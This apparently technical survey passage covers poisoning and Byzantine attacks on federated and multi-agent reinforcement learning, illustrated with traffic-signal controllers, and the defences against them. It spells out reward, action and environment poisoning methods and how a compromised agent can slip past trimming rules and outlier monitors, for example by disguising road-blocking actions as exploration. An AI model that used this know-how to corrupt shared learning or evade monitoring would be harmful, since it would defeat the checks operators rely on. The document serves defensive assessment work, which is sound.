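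*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies an attacker who corrupts only what one participant experiences. For example, someone could buy a participating device and feed false signals to its sensors. The attacker does not know how the environment works and cannot see the other participants' data. The participant trains on the false data and sends the server the result, so the update is not forged and comes from a real member.

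In the main version of the attack, the attacker works out which changes to the rewards would most reduce the policy's training objective, then shifts the rewards in that direction by a fixed budget, ε, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes. A budget of 1 spread evenly over an episode of 300 steps alters each reward by about 0.06.

If participants also share critics, the attacker needs a second critic. A critic trained on false rewards gives false values, so the attacker can't use it to work out which false rewards do the most damage. The attacker therefore trains a public critic on the false rewards and sends it to the server, and keeps a private one trained on the true rewards. In the tests, this worked better than using a single critic for both purposes.

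Ma and colleagues ran systems of three or four participants, one of them corrupted, on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Training lasted 200 rounds of 50 local steps each, and the budget was 1. After every round they measured the shared policy's average reward over 100 test episodes. The attack lowered this reward. With a plain policy-gradient method, the drop was obvious on the pole-balancing task but slight on a related pendulum task. The drop was more consistent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used actor-critic method. Random changes to the rewards did little against PPO because the honest participants' updates outweighed them.

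For the plain method, the largest systems that one participant could poison with this budget had three and four participants. Larger systems required more corrupted participants or bigger lies. On the pole-balancing task, a fixed proportion of corrupted participants was enough in systems of 4 to 100. With a budget of 100, a single corrupted participant could poison a system of 100. But that budget, spread evenly over 300 steps, changes each reward by about 5.8 points, and the standard pole-balancing task gives 1 point per step. A simple check on the range of rewards might catch such changes, if someone other than the attacker runs it.

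The paper also proves that the attack lowers the system's objective in the round where it occurs. The proof assumes one corrupted participant, one local step per round, plain averaging, a small enough budget, and a technical condition that the authors verify only in a special case. It does not cover the experiments, which use 50 local steps per round.

The one-number example suggests why the proportion of corrupted participants matters. Suppose the data of four honest participants support a value of 0 and the data of one corrupted participant support 10. Each participant starts every round from the server's value and moves towards the value its own data support, so the shared value settles at the average, 2. To bring the shared value to 10, the attacker would have to train towards 50, or towards 1,000 if there were 100 participants.

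This limit holds only while the corrupted participant starts from the server's value. If it ignores the server and sends 10 every round, and the honest participants learn little between rounds, the shared value again rises to 2, 3.6 and then 4.88, so averaging at the server does not by itself prevent the takeover.

### What to inspect

The assessor should list every source whose numbers enter an averaging step, and check that receivers verify each message's source and confirm that nobody has altered it. This verification would block the link attack that Lee and Panagou simulated, but not a genuine member that misbehaves. The direction of the links also matters. If messages on the example road travel only downstream, controller 1 receives none. This makes it a stubborn member by design, and the other four controllers learn to serve junction 1 even without an attack.

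Neighbours average their critics and, in the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, their reward estimates. Federated systems average the participants' policies themselves, which may also let an attacker plant hidden triggers. In each case, the assessor should trace the numbers back to the rewards and sensors that produced them and ask whether anyone besides the member can check those sources. Signed software and encrypted links do not help against local environment poisoning, because the software and messages are genuine, but a second detector that the member does not control might help.

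A bench test can show whether a member's controller is ignoring its neighbours. If the assessor adds 1 to each of the four incoming values, each weighted 1/5, the controller's next estimate should be about 0.8 higher than otherwise. If the estimate is unchanged, the controller is not averaging. The assessor should also use the simulator to switch off averaging for one member at a time and record how much team return is lost in each case.

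A compromised agent may pass the bench test and stop averaging later. In a fully connected team, the other agents could notice, because each receives all five values and can calculate the average. In the example above, an honest fifth agent would send 2 in the second round, not 10. Real agents also change their estimates through learning, so the check must allow for some difference from the average. On a road where controllers communicate only with adjacent junctions, controller 3 does not receive what controller 1 sent to controller 2, so it cannot check whether controller 2 is averaging.

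None of these checks catches an agent that averages correctly but trains on false rewards. Lee and Panagou cite a proof that optimal learning is generally impossible with Byzantine agents, which are compromised agents that may do or send anything while appearing to function. Inspection can reduce the number of ways an attacker can get in, but the rule for combining estimates has to limit the damage from a compromised agent that passes inspection.

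## Choosing a sharing rule that tolerates dishonest agents

No rule for combining estimates can always tell an honest agent from a dishonest one. Suppose five fully connected controllers each estimate the road's average queue, and the values are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12. If the 12 comes from an honest controller at an unusually busy junction, the right answer is the mean of all five, 5.6. If it is a lie, the right answer is the mean of the other four, 4. The receivers see the same numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one.

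*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves a general version of this. When some agents are dishonest (Byzantine), no algorithm is guaranteed to learn the values under the plain average of the honest agents' rewards. The paper then relaxes the goal to a weighted average, but if f agents may be dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee that more than |N| − f of the |N| honest agents get a positive weight. With four honest controllers and one dishonest one, an algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for three of the honest controllers, but not for all four.

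A sharing rule therefore has to assume something about the team or the attacker. Some rules assume that values from honest agents are close together, others assume that all agents have the same task, and the newest assume that the attacker controls only the links between agents.

### Trimming the extremes

Under a *trimmed mean*, each agent sorts the values it holds, drops the F largest and the F smallest, and averages the rest, where F is the number of dishonest agents the rule should tolerate. Suppose the honest values are 3, 4, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4, and a fifth, dishonest agent sends 40. The plain mean is 11.2. With F = 1, the trimmed mean is (4 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4.33, and it stays the same if the dishonest agent sends 4,000 instead.

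A lie of 5 also produces 4.33, because the rule drops the 3 and only one of the two fives. The attacker gets the same shift by reporting the same value as an honest controller, so a monitor looking for outliers would find nothing.

Trimming also discards honest values. If the fifth value is an honest 12, the result is again 4.33, although the true average is 5.6. The team then learns to give too little weight to its busiest junction. A larger F makes this worse, because with F = 2 the five controllers keep only the middle value, 4.

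Trimming needs a well-connected network, because every agent discards up to 2F of the values it receives. The usual requirement is *(2F + 1)-robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. If each agent in a (2F + 1)-robust network discards 2F values, the remaining network is 1-robust, so information can still spread through the whole team.

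Five fully connected controllers form a 3-robust network and can tolerate one dishonest member. Tolerating two requires nine fully connected controllers. If controllers communicate only with adjacent junctions, the network is just 1-robust. Controller 1 then has a single neighbour, and a version of the rule that always keeps the agent's own value would discard that neighbour's value whenever the two differed, so Controller 1 would learn alone.

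The F in the rule can count adversaries in the whole team or among each agent's neighbours. *An Algorithm for Adversary Aware Decentralized Networked MARL* (Sarkar, 2023) takes the second approach. It assumes that at most a fraction q of any agent's neighbours are adversarial, and that every agent knows q but not which neighbours are adversarial. Honest agents drop the F highest and F lowest values, where F is the largest number of adversarial neighbours any honest agent has. A large network can then contain many adversaries if they are spread out.

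This is a strong assumption. If 10% of members are compromised at random and each agent has ten neighbours, a cap of two compromised neighbours fails for about 7% of agents. An attacker who can choose which members to take over would concentrate them around one target. Sarkar also gives no proof that the algorithm converges.

Trimming is also weak when agents exchange several parameters, because it treats each one separately. Figura and colleagues demonstrate this with three honest agents whose rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in one state (here called "quiet") and 4 points lower in another ("busy"). Each agent estimates the team's average reward with two parameters, the average in the quiet state and the change from it in the busy state. The correct values are 2 and −4. A Byzantine agent sends 5 and −10 in every round.

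The honest agents trim both numbers every time, but they also drop the lowest honest base along with the 5, and the highest honest change along with the −10. The base therefore drifts up and the change drifts down. In the busy state the two errors largely cancel, so rewards received there do little to correct them. In the simulation, the estimate for the quiet state rose above the reward of any honest agent. If the two states are equally common and the learning steps are small, the base settles at 3.5 and the change at −6.

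### Reducing each message to one number

Figura and colleagues fix this by *projection*, which turns each neighbour's message into a single number before trimming. The method relies on a property of linear models. A local update moves an agent's parameters only along the feature vector φ, a list of numbers that describes the current situation and is the same for every agent. The size of the move depends on the learning rate α and on the agent's estimation error, which for the reward estimate is the reward it received minus the reward it predicted. A receiver with parameters λ can therefore work out, from a neighbour's updated parameters λ̃, what the neighbour's error must have been:

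ε = φ·(λ̃ − λ) / (α‖φ‖²)

The result is exact if both agents had the same parameters before the update, and approximate otherwise. The receiver drops up to H errors above its own and up to H below it, where H is the number of Byzantine agents to tolerate. It then averages the rest and moves its old parameters along φ by the average.

In the example, the busy state has φ = (1, 1). Suppose α = 0.1 and everyone holds the correct parameters (2, −4), which predict a reward of −2. The third agent receives a reward of −1, so its error is 1 and it sends (2.1, −3.9). The receiver calculates 0.2/0.2 = 1, the true error. From the Byzantine agent's (5, −10), it calculates (3 − 6)/0.2 = −15 and trims it. Any vector the attacker sends has the same effect as claiming a single error, so the attacker can no longer push the base up and the change down in the same message.

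Some bias remains. The honest errors are −1, 0 and 1, which average 0, so the second agent should not move. Instead, it drops the −15 and the 1, averages the −1 and the 0, and moves by −0.5. This move is still within the range of the honest errors.

The guarantee is correspondingly loose. If the critics are linear, at most H agents are Byzantine and the network is (2H + 1)-robust, the honest agents' estimates converge to a common bounded value with probability 1. Their policies end up within a bounded distance of a local optimum for the honest agents' average reward. Lee and Panagou point out that this distance is generally difficult to characterise, so an operator can't convert it into a number of vehicles. The result for policies also assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies converge, but an attacker has no reason to make them do so.

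Projection needs no extra messages, and its network condition does not become stricter as the number of parameters grows. Methods that eliminate Byzantine agents' influence on a shared vector need a number of honest agents proportional to the number of attackers times the number of parameters, which rules them out for large models. But for neural networks, Figura and colleagues apply projection only to the output layer and trim the hidden layers parameter by parameter. The convergence proof does not cover this version, and the hidden layers may still have the weakness that projection was meant to remove.

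### Replacing the server when everyone has the same task

Dishonest updates are easier to contain in a federated system whose agents all have the same task, as at the similar junctions in five towns. Honest updates then differ only by chance. Averaging each update over 100 episodes instead of using one cuts this variance by a factor of 100, so a dishonest update must be much closer to the honest ones to go undetected. Controllers on a shared road have different rewards, so averaging over more episodes does not remove the differences between their honest updates.

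Byzantine-tolerant federated methods usually filter updates at a trusted server, so an attacker who compromises that server controls the whole training process. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the server with an agreement protocol. Each iteration has three stages.

1. *Estimation.* Every agent runs its policy for a batch of episodes, estimates in which direction to change the policy, and sends this gradient to all the others.
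2. *Robust aggregation.* Each agent combines the gradients it received with a rule that limits the effect of a dishonest minority, and updates its own policy.
3. *Averaging agreement.* The agents exchange their updated policies over several rounds and pull them back together.

The third stage is needed because a Byzantine agent can send different gradients to different recipients, which would make the honest agents' policies drift apart. Each round of agreement at least halves the largest difference within a large group of honest agents, so ten rounds shrink a difference of 1 to less than 0.001. The protocol must also limit how far it shifts the group's average.

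The method tolerates any share of Byzantine agents below one quarter, compared with one half for the version with a trusted server. A group of five can therefore include one Byzantine agent, and a group of 13 can include three. All agents must communicate directly with each other in synchronised rounds, and messages from honest agents must arrive unaltered. Each agreement round among 13 agents takes 156 messages, each containing a full policy, so an iteration with ten rounds takes 1,560.

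Jordan and colleagues prove that most participants reach an approximately stationary policy, where small changes bring almost no improvement. Without attackers, each of K agents needs on the order of 1/(Kε³) episodes to reduce the gradient's size to ε, so each agent needs fewer episodes as the federation grows. If a fixed fraction of the agents is Byzantine, the bound becomes 1/ε⁴ however many agents join, which is the same bound as for a basic policy-gradient learner working alone.

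The experiments were more favourable than the bound. In pole balancing and a simulated moon landing, 13 agents, three of them Byzantine, performed nearly as well as an unattacked team that used plain averaging. They also learned faster than a single agent running the same algorithm. The attackers took random actions, sent large noise in place of gradients, or chose gradients that brought the team's average close to zero. Random actions barely affected plain averaging in pole balancing but broke it in the moon landing, so testing a defence only on an easy task may not show whether it works.

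### Comparing copies that arrive by different routes

If every agent is honest and the attacker controls only links, a receiver needs to check that a value is the one the sender sent, but doesn't need to judge whether it is plausible. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) uses redundant copies to check this. Each agent sends its neighbours a value labelled with its own name, and the neighbours relay the values they receive. The receiver therefore gets copies of the same value through several two-hop routes, and accepts it if at least 3F + 1 copies are identical. F is the number of links the attacker can tamper with in each of the two rounds, sending and relaying.

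With F = 1, the threshold is four. In the first round, tampering with one link can give the agents at both ends a false value for controller 1. Both may relay it in the second round, when the attacker can add one more false copy on another link. A receiver therefore gets at most three false copies, so four identical copies must be genuine. The receiver accepts the genuine value of 12 and rejects a false value of 5, even though 5 is plausible.

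A route between two agents is either a direct link or a common neighbour. A pair of agents needs seven routes for four genuine copies to survive, because the attacker can spoil two copies in the first round and one in the second.

#### Why this reaches the optimum

Lee and Panagou's later actor-critic paper gives two reasons why trimming falls short of the optimum. First, a false value within the accepted range is still included in the average. Second, agents drop values independently, so agent A may use agent B's value while B drops A's. This mismatch causes errors even when all five controllers are honest.

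Suppose the controllers again hold 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12, with F = 1, but each always keeps its own value. The controller with 12 drops the 3 and gets (4 + 4 + 5 + 12)/4 = 6.25. The others all drop the 12. The controller with 3 gets 4, and the remaining three, which also drop the 3, get 4.33. The team's average falls from 5.6 to 4.65 in one round, without any attack. The busy junction's value has a total weight of only 1/4 across the team's updates, but correct averaging requires 1.

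The redundancy filter avoids both problems. False values never enter the average, and the network condition ensures that acceptance is mutual. The condition excludes borderline pairs because, if two agents had exactly four routes between them, the attacker could spoil one copy in one direction, and only one agent would accept the other's value. The network must therefore be *(6F + 1, 0)-redundant*, meaning that every pair has either at least 6F + 1 routes or none, and the pairs with enough routes connect the whole team.

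Under this condition, the agents learn exactly as they would with the unprotected algorithm on a network of only the accepted pairs, with no attacker present. The original convergence proof then applies, so every agent's values converge to the team's optimal values with probability 1. The proof covers Q-learning with a finite table, where all agents see the state and the joint action and keep revisiting every combination of the two. Even if the state of the road were just its 9⁵ possible sets of detector readings, the table would have almost 1.9 million entries.

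#### What the network must look like

An engineer can build a suitable network by choosing 6F + 1 core agents and connecting each of them to everyone. For F = 1, this construction needs at least eight agents, seven of them core, so five controllers are too few. The number of steps needed to check whether an existing network is suitable grows with the cube of the number of agents, and is about 125,000 for a team of 50. No efficient test is known for (2F + 1)-robustness, and trying every pair of groups among 50 agents would mean checking about 3.6 × 10²³ cases.

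The actor-critic version can work with fewer routes. It accepts the most common copy if at least r − F copies match, where r must exceed 2F. Every pair must have either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1. For F = 1 and r = 3, each pair must have at least three routes or none, and two matching copies are enough. On the example road, an engineer could connect controllers 2, 3 and 4 to everyone and leave out only the link between 1 and 5.

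In the actor-critic version, F covers both rounds together, so altering one message in each round counts as F = 2, but as F = 1 in the Q-learning version. F = 2 requires at least five routes between each pair of controllers, and five controllers allow at most four. The guarantee on the road therefore covers one altered message per step.

With linear critics, the actor-critic version's estimates converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. The policies then converge to the kind of local solution that actor-critic learning normally reaches, which may not be the best overall.

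Relaying makes agents send much more data. An agent with nine neighbours normally sends nine values per step. With relaying it sends up to 90, nine of its own and 81 of its neighbours'. Each value is one number in the Q-learning version, but in the actor-critic version it is a full set of parameters for the critic and the reward estimate.

#### What the tests showed

Lee and Panagou tested the Q-learning version on ten simulated robots that had to complete six tasks in sequence, each by a pair of robots. In each round, the attacker inserted the value 10,000 on one randomly chosen link. The agents found the optimal pair for all six tasks with the redundancy filter, but chose the wrong pair for four of them with an earlier trimming method. Trimming removes a value as extreme as 10,000, so the agents probably chose wrongly because it also discarded honest values.

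In the circle-formation task, the actor-critic version matched the reward of an unattacked team with F = 1 and with F = 2. Trimming and projection both settled at visibly lower rewards. The agents used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. Both tests used communication networks built to satisfy the redundancy condition, and only links were attacked, so the results do not show how the three rules compare when a member lies.

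#### Why a lying member gets through

The proofs assume that every member follows the procedure. If controller 2 reports a false estimate, everyone accepts it because identical copies arrive by every route. The filter confirms only that controller 2 sent the value, not that the value is true. Because the filter never drops extreme values, it protects against a lying member less well than trimming does, and a single stubborn member can take over the team, as under plain averaging. Trimming the confirmed values would restore some protection but would also bring back the bias that the filter was designed to avoid.

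Verifying each message's source is a simpler way to reject altered messages. With digital signatures, an agent needs only one intact copy of a message, however many false ones arrive. Some redundancy is still useful, because an attacker who controls the only link between two agents can block messages without forging any.

### Matching the rule to the threat

| Rule | Threat covered | Network needed | Guarantee |
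|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Up to F dishonest members | (2F + 1)-robust | Near-optimal values in table-based Q-learning; estimates can be badly wrong when agents trim parameters separately |
| Trimming with a cap on dishonest neighbours (Sarkar) | At most a known fraction of each agent's neighbours | Adversaries spread out; no robustness condition given | None proved |
| Projection, then trimming (Figura and colleagues) | Up to H dishonest members whose policies settle | (2H + 1)-robust | Policies within a bounded distance of a local optimum, with linear critics |
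| Robust aggregation and agreement (Jordan and colleagues) | Under a quarter of participants, all with the same task | Everyone connected, synchronised rounds | Approximately stationary policies for most participants |
| Redundancy filter, Q-learning (Lee and Panagou) | F tampered links per round, no dishonest members | (6F + 1, 0)-redundant | Optimal values |
| Redundancy filter, actor-critic (Lee and Panagou) | F altered messages per step, no dishonest members | (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant, r > 2F | Same limits as without an attack, with linear critics |

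For five fully connected controllers with linear critics, projection with H = 1 has the best theoretical support against a dishonest member. If the controllers can reach only adjacent junctions, none of the rules with a proven guarantee applies, and the operator should add links before choosing a rule. If the threat description includes both dishonest members and tampered links, signing the messages and then using projection is sensible. Choosing the redundancy filter because it has the strongest guarantee would be a mistake if an attacker could take over a controller.

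All these rules act only on messages, so they do not undo a compromised member's harmful actions. Figura and colleagues define success as finding the best policy for the honest agents in an environment that the Byzantine agents still affect. They consider harmful actions difficult to resist in their setting because agents do not know each other's policies. If controller 2 kept the main road at red, perfect filtering would give the other four controllers good timings for a blocked road, but the queue at junction 2 would remain. In a federation of separate towns, the damage would stay in the town with the compromised controller, but filtering would not clear that town's traffic either.

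## Checking the exploration phase

Even if agents send only honest messages, each one still learns from the results of its own actions, including exploratory ones. An attacker can falsify those results, or use one agent's behaviour to make true results misleading. A compromised agent can also pass off harmful actions as exploration. On a working road, exploration delays traffic even without an attack.

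### How false rewards stop agents from trying good actions

Suppose controller 3 correctly estimates that a main-road green clears 9.6 vehicles and a side-street green clears 7. For simplicity, these results never vary, and the controller counts only immediate effects. Its learning rate is 0.1. An attacker reports a reward of 0 for three main-road greens in a row, and the estimate falls from 9.6 to 8.64, 7.78 and then 6.998. A controller that never explores will choose the side street from then on. It collects no more evidence about the main road, so the error remains after the attack ends.

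With ε = 0.1, the controller still tries a main-road green in 5% of steps. The first unfalsified reward raises the estimate to 7.26, and the controller returns to the better action. Recovery takes 20 steps on average, or just over three minutes. With ε = 0.01, it takes 200 steps, or 33 minutes. Low exploration also makes the error easier to maintain, because the controller tries the main road less often and the attacker has to falsify a reward only when it does.

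*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) presents two attacks that exploit this effect. One picks an action at random for each situation and reduces the reward whenever the learner takes it. The other penalises every action except a randomly chosen one. The attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm or how the environment works, and rarely has to intervene once the learner avoids the penalised actions. Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight simulated control tasks, limiting the attacker to between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. In most cases at least one of the attacks made the learner's best policy much worse, while penalties at random times usually had little effect. Some attacks failed, for example against one algorithm on a moon-landing task.

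*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on controlling a wireless network, describes an attacker who reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the learner's recent results are good. This makes helpful actions look harmful just as the learner has found them.

The size of each false reward matters too. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, prove two limits for a single Q-learner that sees the full state. The learner eventually finds the best policy, despite the attack, if the attacker can change each reward by less than

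(1 − γ) × gap / 2

The gap is the difference in long-run value between the best action and the next best, in the situation where that difference is smallest. If the gap is 2.6 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.13 vehicles. An attack is certain to be possible above a second threshold, which is (1 + γ)/2 times the amount by which the best action beats the attacker's preferred one. If that amount is also 2.6, this threshold is 2.47 vehicles. The threat description for the road allows false rewards of up to 5 vehicles, well above this threshold.

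Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards that differ clearly between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would not help against a falsified detector, because it would multiply the error as well.

### Poisoning the whole team

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study an attacker positioned between a team and its environment. The attacker wants the agents to follow a target policy, and can change any action before it takes effect and any reward before an agent receives it. Liu and Lai measure the amount of tampering as the number of changed actions plus the total size of the changes to rewards. They call an attack efficient and successful if both this amount and the number of departures from the target policy grow more slowly than the number of training steps. Each agent in their model has its own reward,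 so a team with a common reward is a special case.

*Action poisoning* changes only actions. It works if, in every situation, some joint action is worse for every agent than the attacker's target. When any agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces the team's joint action with either the target or the worse one. In a team of five, the probability of the worse one is 10% if one agent departs, 20% if two do, and so on. Every agent therefore does better by following the target.

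*Reward poisoning* changes only rewards, by reporting lower ones to agents that depart from the target. This works if the target's own rewards are far enough above the lowest possible reward.

Liu and Lai prove that for some games and targets, neither method is enough, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment. An efficient attacker has to leave agents alone when they comply, because otherwise it would have to keep interfering at every step. The target must therefore look best at its true rewards. If the target gives some agent the lowest possible reward, no reward within the normal range can make the alternatives look worse to that agent. An attacker could report rewards outside the range, but a simple range check would catch them.

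The *mixed attack* avoids this problem in most cases. If an agent chooses an action other than its target, the attacker carries out the target action anyway and reports a reward of 0. The environment therefore behaves as if every agent had complied. If complying always earns a positive reward, the attacker needs to know only the target.

The cost of the mixed attack depends on the agents' *regret*, the reward an agent gives up by learning instead of following the best fixed policy from the start. If each of m agents has regret of at most R(T) after T steps, and the lowest target reward is R_min, the expected number of departures is at most mR(T)/R_min, and the expected cost is at most twice that. For example, if five agents each have a regret of √T over a million steps and the lowest target reward is 0.5, the expected number of departures is at most 10,000 in five million decisions, and the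 expected cost is at most 20,000.

An attacker who does not yet know which policy to impose can find out by experimenting with the team. For a while, the attacker overrides all the agents' actions, reports a reward of 1 whatever happens, and observes the actual results. Liu and Lai prove that this works against V-learning, a decentralised algorithm. The amount of tampering required grows in proportion to K^(2/3), where K is the number of training episodes, so a thousand times as many episodes require only a hundred times as much tampering.

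These guarantees apply to learners whose departures from their preferred action become rare. A controller with two actions and a constant ε of 0.1 departs in 5% of steps for as long as it learns, and the attacker has to intervene each time. Constant exploration therefore keeps producing evidence, although it does not prevent the attack. An assessor can look for this evidence by comparing the signal each controller ordered with the one the lamps displayed, and the reported rewards with an independent count of the queues.

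The proofs cover finite tables of states and actions, and assume that every agent sees the full state and that the attacker has access to all the agents' actions and rewards. On the road, such an attacker would have to control the roadside network, which is much more than one compromised controller.

#### Why attacking agents separately costs more

Agents can also learn *offline*, from records of earlier exploration. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who edits the rewards in these records before training begins. It uses a small two-player game to explain why the attacker should plan for all the agents together. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

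| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both agents to take action 1. Action 1 is already one point better for each agent, whatever the other does, so the attacker does not need to change anything.

An attacker who treats the agents separately would ignore the partner's action. Suppose there are 200 records, with 90 for each cell where the agents took different actions and 10 for each cell where they took the same action. For either agent, the average reward is then 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2. Action 1 looks worse only because the partner mostly took action 2 in those records, which lowered the reward. To reverse the order, the attacker would have to change rewards by more than 60 points per agent, or 120 in total, even though the intended result required no changes.

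An assessor who adds up the effort needed to attack each agent can therefore overestimate what an attacker needs. However, the example depends on the agents seeing each other's actions in the records. Independent learners that see only their own actions would estimate 1.2 and 1.8 and choose action 2.

Poisoning a large team can require many reward changes. Wu and colleagues make the target action best for each agent whatever its teammates do, which in the worst case means changing rewards for every combination of teammates' actions. With two actions each, there are 16 such combinations per agent in a team of five and 524,288 in a team of twenty. The records must also include every joint action in every situation; otherwise, there are learners that the attacker cannot force to adopt the target actions. An attacker can also plant hidden triggers in pooled experience, and these need a separate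 check.

### Poisoning through a teammate's behaviour

An attacker who controls only controller 2 cannot edit controller 3's rewards, but can change what controller 3 experiences. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a one-step example that is easy to adapt to traffic control. Controller 2 normally releases every column of vehicles. Controller 3 can use a timing suited to a released column, one suited to a held column, or a compromise between the two. It earns a reward of 1 if its timing matches what controller 2 does, 0 if it doesn't match, and r for the compromise.

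The attacker wants controller 3 to learn the compromise, which earns r. If controller 2 releases columns with probability p, the better of the two specialised timings earns the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least 0.5. With r = 0.7, the attack works if controller 2 releases between 30% and 70% of columns at random. With r = 0.4, nothing controller 2 does can make the compromise the best choice. An attacker who can change the rewards could succeed in both cases by raising r above 1.

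Deciding whether an attacker can impose a given policy in this way is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The paper gives an efficient method for cases where the teammate's actions affect the victim's rewards but not the next state. That method does not help on the road, because controller 2's actions change the traffic that controller 3 observes next.

The paper also tested search algorithms for such attacks in four simulated settings, including a warehouse where the victim ordered stock and the attacker controlled demand. The attacks found by these algorithms often had a lower attack cost than simple hand-written ones. In the warehouse and a small navigation task, attacks were less likely to succeed when the victim learned less accurately or the attacker had only partial control of the teammate, and the search sometimes found no solution. The experiments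 used two agents, and the victim learned to respond to a teammate that the attacker had already corrupted.

More exploration by controller 3 would not correct the error during such an attack, because each trial gives a true result for a road on which controller 2 is unreliable. To check for this, an assessor can retrain controller 3 in a simulator with a trusted copy of controller 2 and compare the new policy with the original. If they differ, the assessor should examine what controller 2 did during the original training.

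### Problems that resist cheap poisoning

Some learning problems are hard to poison even when the learner has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that identifies such problems for a single learner in a linear decision process. In this kind of process, the rewards and the probability of each next state are linear functions of known features of the current state and action.

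The test considers false rewards that stay within a size limit and leave the target actions' rewards unchanged. It finds the largest margin by which such rewards can make each target action better than every alternative. If the margin is positive, an attacker can impose the target actions with an amount of tampering that becomes negligible relative to the length of training. If not, the amount of tampering must grow in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner.

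For example, suppose a controller chooses a green light of 10, 20 or 30 seconds and assumes that the reward changes linearly with the duration. A straight line is highest at one end, so an attacker can make 10 or 30 seconds look best, but never 20. The controller therefore resists small-scale poisoning aimed at 20 seconds, but remains vulnerable to attacks aimed at 10 or 30. An assessor should run the test for every policy that would do serious harm.

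Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. For each task, they used 100 versions where the test predicted that an attack would succeed and 100 where it predicted failure. The learner ended up with the attacker's target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the versions where the test predicted success. This also happened in 7% to 12% of the versions where it predicted failure, which is too many for a safety case based on the test alone. The test can also give different results for two approximations of the same task, and the paper gives no guarantee for the original, non-linear task. Nor does the test account for the effect of teammates learning at the same time.

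### Harmful actions that pass for exploration

In an example with a larger junction, the controller chooses among five signal phases, one of which blocks the main road. It explores with ε = 0.2, drawing from all five phases with equal probability. As long as its preferred phase doesn't block the road, it blocks the road by chance in 0.2/5 = 4% of steps. A compromised controller blocks it in 8% of steps.

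A supervisor can compare the two explanations with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observed actions if the controller is compromised divided by their probability if it is honest. Each blocking phase multiplies this ratio by 0.08/0.04 = 2. Any other phase multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958. With logarithms, these factors add up, and the average gain per step from a compromised controller is

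0.08 × ln(0.08/0.04) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.96) = 0.0555 − 0.0392 = 0.0163

Reaching odds of 100 to 1 requires a total of ln 100 = 4.605. This takes about 4.605/0.0163, or roughly 280 steps (47 minutes).

With 1% exploration, an honest controller blocks the road in only 0.2% of steps, so each blocking phase multiplies the ratio by 40. The average gain is

0.08 × ln(0.08/0.002) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.998) = 0.2951 − 0.0749 = 0.2202

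The same odds now take about 21 steps, or three and a half minutes.

A more careful attacker would block the road less often. The table uses the same calculation for other rates.

| Exploration rate | Blocking by chance | Blocking if compromised | Steps to 100 to 1 | Blocking phases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 280 | 23 |
| 20% | 4% | 5% | 3,800 | 190 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 8% | 21 | 2 |
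| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5,900 | 24 |

An attacker who always blocks the road at twice the chance rate can do so about as many times before being exposed at either level of exploration. But at 1% exploration, these blockages are spread over more than 16 hours instead of 47 minutes. With less exploration, the attacker must therefore choose between being exposed quickly and doing harm at a much lower rate.

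The calculation assumes that the supervisor starts with even odds. If only one controller in a thousand is expected to be compromised, reaching final odds of 100 to 1 takes about 710 steps at 20% exploration and 52 at 1%. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor knows the exploration rate and the attacker's rate, and that steps are independent. Real signals often hold a phase for several steps, which makes consecutive actions weaker evidence than the formula implies. Finally, the formula assumes that evidence builds up smoothly. At 1% exploration it comes in large jumps, so the true average from even odds is nearer 28 steps than 21.

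If the assumptions hold, an honest controller's ratio has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the supervisor watches, so the chance of any false alarm among five honest controllers is at most 5%. But early in training, an honest controller may mistakenly prefer the blocking phase and choose it in 84% of steps, which would quickly trigger a false alarm. The supervisor should therefore apply the test only after the controller's preferences have settled.

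A simple count still misses an attacker who keeps the total normal but chooses when to act. Suppose a column of vehicles is arriving in 10% of steps, and the compromised controller blocks the road only during those steps, in 40% of them. It still blocks the road in 4% of all steps, but a test that treats steps with an arriving column separately reaches 100 to 1 in about 46 steps. This test works only if the supervisor can see the columns and has guessed that they matter.

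It would be better to prevent exploration from hiding extra blocking phases. If the supervisor supplies the random draws and knows the controller's preferred phase, it can tell which blocking phases exploration would have produced. If a controller adds others in 4% of steps, the first would appear after 25 steps on average, whatever the exploration rate. After training, if the team no longer explores, a detector can compare its actions with a fixed policy.

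### Trial actions have real effects

Honest exploration can also do harm. Together, five of these controllers would block the main road by chance 72 times an hour at 20% exploration, and fewer than four times an hour at 1%.

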